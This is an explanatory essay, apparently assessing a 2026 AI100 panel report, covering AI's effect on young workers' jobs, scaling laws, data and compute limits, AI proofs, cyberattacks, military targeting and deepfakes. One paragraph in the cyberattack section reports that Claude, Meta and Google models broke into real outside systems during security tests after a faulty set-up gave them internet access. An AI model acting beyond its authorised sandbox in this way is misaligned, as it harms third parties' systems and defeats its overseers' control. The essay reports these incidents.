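US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Higher rates make expansion more expensive, and a company that stops expanding hires fewer people. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates for the decline, while other critics pointed to over-hiring by technology companies, remote work and the after-effects of the pandemic.

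Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other ways. To test the interest-rate explanation, for example, they compared occupations whose employment had reacted similarly to past rate changes. The table shows how far young workers' employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind growth in the least exposed fifth.

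| Adjusted for | Gap in growth, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap. Construction is very sensitive to them but has little exposure to AI, so rising rates should have hurt many of the less exposed jobs more. The measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it could miss an effect on office work. But the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, which is hard to explain if rates were the main cause.

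To test whether over-hiring explained the gap, the economists removed technology firms from the data and, separately, all computer occupations. The gap barely changed in either case. They also looked at firms with records going back to 2018. Young workers in exposed jobs had gained about 13 points on their peers by mid-2020 and lost that lead by November 2022. If companies had only been undoing their pandemic hiring, the decline should have stopped there, but it continued for about another 17 points.

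The tax explanation concerns a rule that, from 2022, stopped US companies from deducting the full cost of developing software in the year they paid for it. They had to spread the deduction over five years instead. A start-up with $1 million of revenue and $1 million of programmers' pay made no profit, yet in the first year it could deduct only $100,000 and owed tax on the other $900,000. This could well have discouraged companies from hiring programmers, but it doesn't explain why the gap remains when the data exclude computer jobs. The gap also widened in the year after Congress restored the full deduction for American research in July 2025.

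The study's biggest difficulty is separating the effect of AI from that of education. Adjusting for education halves the gap, and the 8.0 points left after all three adjustments could be due to chance. If graduates are struggling for some unrelated reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimates are closer to AI's real effect. But if AI is good at the work that universities prepare people for, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because exposed jobs and graduate jobs are largely the same.

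The timing also suggests that AI caused only part of the decline. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the figures monthly, finds that with the fullest set of adjustments the decline became statistically significant only in 2024. It attributes the earlier decline mostly to other causes. The 19% shortfall starts in 2022, so it probably overstates AI's effect.

Earlier editions of the study reported declines of 13% and then 16%, after adjusting for changes at each firm. The 19% headline figure is not adjusted this way, so the three numbers do not form a single rising series. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that adjusted estimates have become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis.

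### Why other studies find less

The payroll records over-represent large firms and exposed occupations. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked them against the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap for young workers between 2022 and 2024 was 2.2 points, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data. The survey estimate was uncertain enough that the true gap could be zero.

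The gap in professional, information and financial services was similar in both sources, at 21 points in the survey and 23 in the payroll data. These include the sectors the panel named, so two independent sources support its claim about entry-level jobs. The sources differ mainly in education, health care and public administration, where young workers' employment in exposed jobs grew much faster in the survey. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its responses may explain part of this.

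The Budget Lab at Yale University uses another government survey, the monthly Current Population Survey, and has found little relationship between exposure to AI and total employment. This is consistent with the payroll study, which also found no large overall effect. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the payroll data, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups, so those young, exposed workers were about 4.2% of the workforce. If their employment growth was 21 points lower than it would have been, the loss was only about 0.9% of all jobs, and some of those young people found other work.

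Danish evidence more seriously challenges the idea that AI is responsible. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and employment. Their early results, from 2023 and 2024, ruled out average effects on earnings or hours of more than about 2%. They have since found that young people in exposed jobs have fallen behind in Denmark too. But according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), the changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI. If AI were replacing junior staff, we would expect firms that encouraged its use to have cut back more.

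An American study by Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found the opposite. They used résumés and job advertisements, and counted a firm as an AI adopter if it had advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its work. Junior employment fell sharply at these firms compared with others, while senior employment hardly changed. Hiring such specialists is a much bigger commitment than encouraging staff to use a chatbot, which could explain the different results. But firms that hire them may also differ from others in ways that affect junior hiring.

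Another dispute is whether remote work explains the fall in junior hiring in jobs exposed to AI. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, who also used online profiles and job advertisements, found that it could. The proposed reason is that beginners are harder to train when their colleagues work from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis on payroll data as closely as they could, and exposure to AI still predicted a decline.

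### The latest figures

Evidence from late 2026 is just as mixed. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined June, July and August, when most new graduates look for work. Unemployment among recent graduates was no higher than the pattern of the previous four summers would suggest, and it had not risen significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change these results.

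SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. Both findings can be true if most of the rise came before 2026.

Unemployment figures also miss graduates who settle for a worse job, since a computer science graduate who works in a shop counts as employed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that graduates with the most exposed degrees had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. An average for all graduates could easily hide this loss.

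In November, the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the 2005–2019 trend had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. The estimate is weak evidence about AI because, unlike the payroll study, it has no comparison group that could separate AI's effect from those other causes.

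AI may be hurting women's employment more than men's. In the payroll data, 44% of women aged 22 to 25 worked in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 32% of men. *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis of government data, reports that men's employment has grown faster than women's in the most exposed occupations, mainly among people without a bachelor's degree. But young women's employment has also grown more slowly than young men's in the least exposed jobs, so AI cannot fully explain the gap.

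A review published by Brookings, a US think tank, describes the evidence as inconclusive and says it is too early to claim that AI has harmed particular groups. That caution is fair about exactly how much harm AI has done. It seems excessive about whether young people in jobs exposed to AI have fallen behind, since payroll records, a national survey and Danish registers all suggest they have.

### How jobs can go before output rises

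AI could already be eliminating jobs even though its effect on national productivity is too small to see, because a company can replace workers without producing any more. Suppose a firm with 100 employees and sales of $10 million loses two juniors a year to promotion or other employers. It would normally replace them at $60,000 each, but now it buys AI that does the same work for $50,000 per job. The firm has cut 2% of its jobs and saved $20,000, or 0.2% of its sales. Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo call technologies like this "so-so" because they are just good enough to replace people but not to make anyone much richer.

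If a firm produces with 98 people what it used to produce with 100, its output per worker rises by about 2%. If one firm in ten did this, national output per worker would rise by only about 0.2%, which is the size of a routine revision to that statistic.

Hiring can also fall before the AI works. A new recruit may take a year or two to become useful, so a manager who expects AI to do the job by then has a reason not to recruit anyone now. Firms tend to cut hiring before they dismiss people, as Fairlie and Wu note, because a vacancy costs little to cancel. About a third of the organisations in the AI Index's survey data expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year, though almost half expected little or no change. If the firms expecting reductions have overestimated AI, young people will have missed out on jobs with no gain in output, and the firms will later be short of experienced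 staff.

Flat productivity fits the other explanations equally well, however. A company that stops hiring because of interest rates wouldn't become more productive either.

### Plumbers, electricians and robots

The panel forecast that plumbing and domestic electrical work would stay beyond AI for the foreseeable future. Current employment data are consistent with this. The most common AI exposure scores measure what language models can do, so they are low for most physical work. Jobs of that kind have held up well, and employment of young home health aides, for example, has grown since 2022. But the scores are almost no guide to what robots can do, and automating most of a plumber's work would require robots.

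Robots made notable progress in November 2026. Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model for controlling robots, and reported that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested whether general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks.

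Both results come from settings very different from a plumber's work. A factory can deliver the same parts to the same place in good light, and a failed attempt usually wastes a few seconds. A plumber works in a different house each time, often lying under a sink, and has to find a leak that may be behind a wall. Old fittings may be rusted or non-standard, and the plumber has to judge by feel how hard they can be turned without breaking. A simulation leaves out many of these difficulties, yet the best model still failed 39 times.

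Reliability matters more in a home as well. If a repair had 30 steps and a robot got each one right 96% of the time, it would complete only about 29% of repairs without a mistake. To complete 95% of them without a mistake, it could fail at only about one step in 600. A robot that noticed its own mistakes could manage with a lower success rate, but some mistakes, such as bursting a pipe or wiring a socket badly, cause damage before anyone can correct them.

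The forecast is therefore safe for the next year or two, but it covers "the foreseeable future", which has no set end. A language model not built for robotics can now control a humanoid robot well enough to complete more than half of a set of tasks, and AI has improved much faster than most experts expected. Builders could also make the work easier to automate by using whole bathrooms made in factories, where a robot can install the same pipes in the same place every time. Repairs in old houses would probably be among the last jobs to be automated.

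AI can also change these trades without robots. A Google report quoted in Wolf Street's *AI May Not Cause Total Jobs Armageddon Afterall* (2026) describes car technicians and industrial mechanics using AI to interpret test results, trace wiring faults and check machines for wear. They used images and video more than twice as often as workers using AI in general. The same help could let a less experienced electrician take on harder jobs, or a homeowner fix a tap without calling a plumber.

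## Is AI running out of data and money to scale?

AI developers are not yet running out of data or money, although both limit how far they can scale. If growth continues at its recent rate, developers will probably use up the public text worth training on within a few years. One training run takes up a small part of a leading developer's computing budget, but a run 100 times larger would be hard to pay for. Even so, AI models improved faster in 2026 than before, and much of the gain seems to have come from better methods.

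The AI100 panel sees shortages of new, high-quality data and affordable compute, and it expects the next advances to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. But it says it is impossible to predict whether progress will continue or flatten. The headline on Constantin's article, that scaling "is running out of road", goes further than the panel does.

### From the transformer to agents

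The panel's history of the scaling era starts with two designs for neural networks, the transformer and the diffusion model. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and it now underlies almost every large language model. Diffusion models played a similar role in image generation a few years later. A diffusion model is trained to remove random noise from images. To make a new picture, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's description.

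Developers then made these networks much bigger. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022 and its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Developers have since built agents on such models.

### How a transformer predicts the next word

Suppose a transformer has to continue the sentence "The snowman stood in the sun all day, so it".

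1. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a long list of numbers for each one. At this point the list for "it" is the same as in any other sentence.
2. The network scores how relevant each earlier token is to "it". In a simplified case, "snowman" scores 2, "sun" scores 1 and "day" scores 0.
3. It converts the scores into weights by raising the number *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The weights here are 67%, 24% and 9%. The network then mixes information from those tokens into the list for "it" in these proportions. This step is called attention.
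4. It passes each token's list through another set of parameters, which can add things the network learned in training, such as that snow melts.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 dozens of times, with different parameters each time.
6. It uses the final list for the last token to give every token in its vocabulary a probability. "Melted" might get 70%.

Earlier language networks had to read a passage one word after another. In training, a transformer can process all the words of a passage at once, so thousands of chips can share the work. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the leading earlier design, also grows with scale, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

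### The Chinchilla law

Researchers measure a model's prediction error with a number called the loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so 10% gives a loss of 2.30 and 50% gives 0.69. The loss for a whole text is the average over all its tokens, and a lower loss means better predictions.

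In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their losses. They published it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, and people call it the Chinchilla law, after a model they built to test it:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little data.

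Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations to make the prediction (one multiplication and one addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

The table applies the law to four models. The last column converts the loss back into a typical probability for the correct token.

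| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.13 | 11.8% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.91 | 14.8% |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.80 | 16.5% |
| 10 trillion | 200 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 1.75 | 17.4% |

Each model uses 100 times as much compute as the one above it. The loss falls by 0.22, then 0.11, then 0.06, so each hundredfold increase lowers the loss by roughly half as much as the previous one.

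A bigger network cannot make up for a lack of data. If the developer of the second model used 100 times as much compute to enlarge the network but kept the same 2 trillion tokens, the loss would fall to 1.85 instead of 1.80. Even an infinitely large network would only reach 1.84. DeepMind had made this mistake with Gopher, training 280 billion parameters on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data, took about as much compute to train, and did better on most tests.

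Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, later refitted the formula and got somewhat different numbers but the same pattern of diminishing returns.

A small fall in loss can still mean a large gain in ability, because most tokens are easy to guess. Suppose one token in 100 needs real understanding, such as the key step in a proof. If a model's probability for those tokens rises from 10% to 90%, its average loss falls by only 0.022.

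### How much text is left

The best-known estimate of the data limit comes from *Will we run out of data?* (2024), by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI. They put the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, but thought it could be anywhere from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes low-quality pages and allows for using good ones more than once. They expected training datasets to reach the size of this stock between 2026 and 2032.

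A rough calculation gives a date near the start of that range. Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the last very large American models with published training details, used about 15.6 trillion tokens in 2024. Training datasets double in size about every eight months, according to 2025 AI Index figures in Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026). At that rate, a dataset would reach 300 trillion tokens in spring 2027. If the stock is only 100 trillion tokens, the date was spring 2026, and if it is 1,000 trillion, the date is mid-2028. A tenfold error in the estimated stock therefore moves the date by only about two years.

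The growth rate is a less certain assumption, since the leading developers no longer publish the size of their datasets and may already have slowed their growth. Data is also getting harder to access. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that website owners had barred AI developers from more than a quarter of the most important sources in one popular dataset.

When public text runs out, developers can still train models on private documents, conversations with users, video, and synthetic data, meaning data that AI models generate. But Stanford HAI reports in the 2026 AI Index that synthetic data still do not replace real data in pretraining, the first stage of training.

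Models trained on synthetic data, meaning other models' output, can gradually lose information about rare things, a problem known as model collapse. Suppose one document in 100 mentions a certain bird, and a model generates 100 documents to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the bird, in which case the successor's training data contains nothing about it. Developers can largely avoid this by adding synthetic text to human text instead of replacing the human text. Synthetic data also works better where software can check it, as with computer code and many math problems.

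The panel's claim about data is therefore well supported, at least for ordinary public text. But under the Chinchilla law, even a model with 10 trillion parameters needs only 200 trillion tokens, less than the central estimate of the stock. Developers often train smaller models on more text than the law recommends because smaller models are cheaper to run, and this uses up the stock sooner.

### What a training run costs

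IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some among the most capable in the world. He said outsiders usually overestimate the figure.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours on the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip that performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $140 million. The real figure may be higher. The 2025 AI Index put the cost of training the largest Llama 3.1 model at $170 million, and that model used less than 40% as much compute. At the same cost per operation, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $450 million.

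Either amount is small for a leading developer. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes, so one run of this size would be 2% to 5% of that. Much of the rest goes on experiments, training other models and answering customers' requests.

However, the claim covers only "most" Claude models. Replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest ones, Fable and Mythos, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's figures also don't cover OpenAI or Google.

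The panel's view that compute costs too much is more convincing for future runs. At the same prices, a run of 10²⁸ operations would cost $14 billion to $45 billion, and one of 10³⁰ would cost more than $1 trillion. Cheaper chips would reduce these amounts, but probably not fast enough to keep up with the old trend, in which training compute doubled every five months and so grew a hundredfold in less than three years. A run of 10²⁸ operations would also need close to 200 trillion tokens, so a developer that simply kept scaling up would reach the panel's limits on data and money at about the same time.

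### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training that needs less human text. The model attempts a problem many times, software checks the answers, and training makes successful approaches more likely. According to Raschka, later training lets a model use the knowledge it gained in pretraining.

Comparing models with similar pretraining shows how much this can matter. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the pretraining loss of several OpenAI models next to their scores on an index of overall capability.

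| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had much better pretraining than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, while the reasoning model o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. But o3 also uses more inference-time compute, and the two effects are hard to separate because reinforcement learning makes long reasoning useful.

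Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, looked for the same effect in models whose parameters anyone can download. Among reasoning models with equal pretraining loss, capability rose about half as fast (margin of error 35% to 75%) as it did among the best of these models overall. Roughly half of recent progress in these models therefore came from something other than better pretraining, though Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' models.

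Both methods still need compute. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token, but in reinforcement learning it may generate 20,000 tokens and get feedback only on whether one answer was right. With 64 attempts at each problem, that comes to about 1.3 million tokens per problem.

Long answers also take a lot of compute. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 10¹⁴ operations for a 500-token answer and 10¹⁶ for one of 50,000 tokens, including its reasoning. Training that model on the Chinchilla recipe would take 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. If 100 million people each asked one question a day, answering them would use as much compute as the training in 120 days if the answers were short, and in little more than one day if they were long.

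The panel is right that frontier AI development has shifted towards reasoning, but this moves some of the cost from training models to running them. Developers then pay more for each answer, which makes it harder to offer a cheap or free service.

### The loss curves of November and December

On 22 November 2026, less than two weeks after the AI100 report came out, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), tried to persuade developers to adopt loss as a shared measure of progress for safety standards. The figures are also the best public test of whether pretraining has stalled.

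*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has been falling by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

The panel's account of the slow period was accurate, at least for OpenAI. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later training and reasoning. But pretraining began to improve quickly again in early 2026, while the panel was drafting its report, so its account was already going out of date.

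The curve needs careful reading because OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code, and a model could score better simply because its training data included more code. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. The curve also plots loss against time. Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute, because without that nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from bigger training runs. Voss (2026), in *AI Scaling Laws Slow as OpenAI Inference Hits $2.3B*, had reported in August that gains per unit of compute were flattening, and OpenAI's data cannot confirm or refute this.

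Anthropic's figures make a measurement error less likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, gives the losses of Anthropic's own models. They end with a steep fall for an unreleased model from November, which also scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, on overall capability, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The two companies' losses are not directly comparable because each company uses its own test.

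overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. At the current rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in about five or six months.

### How much progress comes from algorithms

Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Algorithmic progress means getting the same ability from less compute, for example through a better network design or better-chosen training data. Estimates of its speed vary widely:

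- Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold each year. A model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2025 would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in 2027.
- An earlier study put the figure at threefold, based on pretraining between 2012 and 2023, according to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).
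- MIRI's own estimate, for 2023 to 2025, is 16-fold to 60-fold.

The highest estimate is doubtful. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objects that the estimate depends heavily on Llama 3.1 and Grok 3. According to the commenter, the developers of both models had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model looks efficient by comparison.

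One way to compare algorithms with compute is to count doublings. If training compute doubles every five months, it doubles 2.4 times a year. A sixfold gain in efficiency is about 2.6 doublings, so algorithms would account for slightly more than half of the combined doublings.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Doublings a year | Share of total progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 40% |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 52% |
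| 16-fold | 4.0 | 63% |
| 60-fold | 5.9 | 71% |

*My picture of the present in AI* suggests a share of perhaps 60% or 80%. If the sixfold estimate is right, "dominated" is a little strong for the industry as a whole, but it could easily be true of Anthropic if the company's training runs grew more slowly than other developers'.

The shares also make algorithms and compute look more independent than they are. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute to test new ideas. Their model rules out AI speeding up its own development through better software alone, which is one of the main points in dispute. McCandlish expects progress to accelerate as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow.

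Some improvements also help larger models more than smaller ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a new design makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. A developer that never trained large models would miss most of the benefit. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

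The December evidence supports the panel's forecast that smarter algorithms would matter more. It also weakens any suggestion that limits on data and compute are already slowing AI.

### Sara Hooker's case against scaling

Sara Hooker, a member of the panel, had argued for years that the field relies too much on size. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she wrote that the relationship between compute and ability is uncertain and keeps changing. In one of her examples, a version of Llama 3 with only 8 billion parameters outperformed Falcon, a 2023 model with 180 billion, within a year. In a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that extra training compute brings diminishing returns and that more of the progress will come from elsewhere.

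Anthropic's disclosure has strengthened her conclusion that laws based on training compute would miss capable models. McCandlish now says that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations may miss them, and since June Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵.

Her examples are weaker evidence that scaling has stopped working. Llama 3 was trained on more than four times as much text as Falcon, so its success came partly from scaling up data. And even if a new small model outperforms an old large one, a new large model might do better still.

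Raschka replies that pretraining never plateaued and only became boring, because reinforcement learning was getting the attention. That is hard to reconcile with how little OpenAI's loss fell between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but it fits 2026 well. Pachocki goes further, arguing that most other techniques merely harness the intelligence that pretraining creates. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) also finds that AI capability "is not plateauing". On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the best score rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. That is evidence of continued progress but not of scaling in particular, since reinforcement learning is especially good at improving models' coding.

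Both sides have money at stake. OpenAI needs investors to believe that bigger data centres will pay off, while Hooker co-founded Adaption Labs, a company betting on more efficient methods.

The two views can be reconciled. If methods stay the same, each extra dollar spent on compute improves a model less than the one before, as the Chinchilla law predicts. But methods keep improving, so the same money buys better performance in both large and small models.

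## Which benefits and dangers does the report say have arrived?

The panel says AI is already speeding up science. It also says AI is changing wars, helping people attack computer systems, and ending the assumption that photographs and recordings are trustworthy. Good evidence supports most of this, although one of the panel's two examples from science is weaker than it looks. In mathematics and cybersecurity, events later in 2026 went well beyond what the panel described.

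### Science and mathematics

According to Smith's list of takeaways, the 2024 Nobel Prizes in Physics and Chemistry recognised that AI is transforming science. The Chemistry prize is good evidence for this. Half of it went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a folded chain of amino acids whose shape largely determines what it does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years.

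AlphaFold compares a protein's chain with similar chains from other species. If a change at one position usually comes with a change at another, the two positions probably touch when the protein folds. The network combines many such clues with patterns from known structures and calculates where each atom should be. DeepMind has published predictions for about 200 million proteins.

The Physics prize is much weaker evidence because it honoured the use of physics to develop AI. John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won it for work on neural networks, most of it from the 1980s. Neither prize justifies the recent spending on data centres. DeepMind trained the prize-winning version of AlphaFold in under two weeks on 128 specialised processor cores, two years before ChatGPT came out.

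Speeding up one step of research also shortens the whole process by less than one might expect. Suppose a new drug takes 12 years, four to find a promising molecule and eight to test it. If AI cuts the first stage to one year, the drug still takes nine. Brynjolfsson said more broadly at a Stanford conference in November that he had never seen "such a gap between the capabilities and what's actually on the ground", according to Stanford HAI's *AI’s Future Is Still a Choice*.

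AI's mathematical capabilities grew very quickly in the weeks around the report's publication. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a fast computer program can approach the best answer to certain problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the proof in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

For example, a host wants to split guests between two rooms so that as many quarrelling pairs as possible are apart. With many guests, finding the best split could take longer than the age of the universe. A method from the 1990s quickly finds a split that separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best one. The proof implies that no fast method can guarantee a higher percentage if some problems with easily checked answers are hard to solve, as nearly all experts believe. OpenAI also released a version for Lean, a program that checks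 every logical step, so people can verify the proof without trusting the model.

An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns prime numbers, such as 7 and 11, which no smaller number except 1 divides exactly. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below a given number. There are about 37.6 billion below a trillion, and the formula is off by only about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that this error grows at most slightly faster than the square root of the number, so the formula stays about this accurate for numbers far too large to check.

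The panel had already listed mathematics among the fields that AI was transforming. That was arguable when the panel wrote most of the report, and obvious by the end of November. The two proofs barely affect the panel's economic finding, though, because neither has a buyer. The first is mainly useful for showing programmers which improvements to stop looking for.

### Cyberattacks

The panel calls cybersecurity a major area of AI misuse. According to Constantin, it notes that AI systems have found serious security flaws in code. Defenders can use the same ability to find and fix flaws, so the effect depends on whether they do so before attackers exploit them.

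By November, people defending computer systems seemed to be falling behind attackers in some places. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a string of outages affecting organisations from Microsoft to the US National Security Agency, and says AI was finding flaws faster than people could patch them. Suppose a software company discovers a flaw and needs 30 days to write a fix and get its customers to install it. The customers are safe if attackers need 60 days to find the flaw, but exposed for 25 days if AI lets attackers find it in five. AI can also help the company write the fix sooner, but it cannot make a busy hospital restart its computers to install it.

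The panel also says that powerful AI systems "might" cause real harm in this area. That wording was out of date before the report appeared. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a faulty set-up had given the models internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. No criminal was involved in these cases, so restricting who can use a model would not have prevented them.

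### War

The panel describes military AI as a "transformative force in active conflicts". The clearest example is the American campaign against Iran in 2026. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the US military used Claude, through a targeting system called Maven, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That was more than double the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

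A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams of officers checked them around the clock, each team would have about 29 minutes per target. Five teams would have about seven minutes each. These figures show that AI made targeting faster, but not whether the targets were the right ones.

Kane and Chaudhry worry that officers will trust the machine too much because it writes fluently and supplies precise coordinates. They cite the HalluLens test, in which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. That range is a poor guide to errors in targeting, because the test dates from 2025 and measures what models remember, whereas a targeting system can give its model current intelligence. But their broader complaint doesn't depend on the test. The Pentagon requires its staff to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release, which leaves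 little time to find out how each one fails.

In September Anthropic revealed that an Iran-linked adversary had used Claude to try to target US naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) says that AI-enabled weapons were already in wide use in Ukraine by the spring of 2025, including an Estonian robotic ground vehicle that can steer itself.

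"Transformative" may still be too strong a word for armed forces as a whole. Kane and Chaudhry warn that without more staff, training and testing, AI will stay confined to a few keen Pentagon offices. The Pentagon also missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its main AI projects.

### Photographs and recordings

The panel says AI-generated media have ended a century-old assumption that photographs and recordings are inherently trustworthy. That assumption was never entirely safe, because people have faked photographs for much longer than a century. But convincing fakes were rare when they took skill and time to make, and now almost anyone can make one in minutes.

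Software that detects fakes helps less than its accuracy suggests. Suppose a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips. A newspaper runs it on 10,000 clips, of which 100 are fake. The detector flags 95 of the fakes and 495 of the genuine clips, so about 84% of the clips it flags are genuine.

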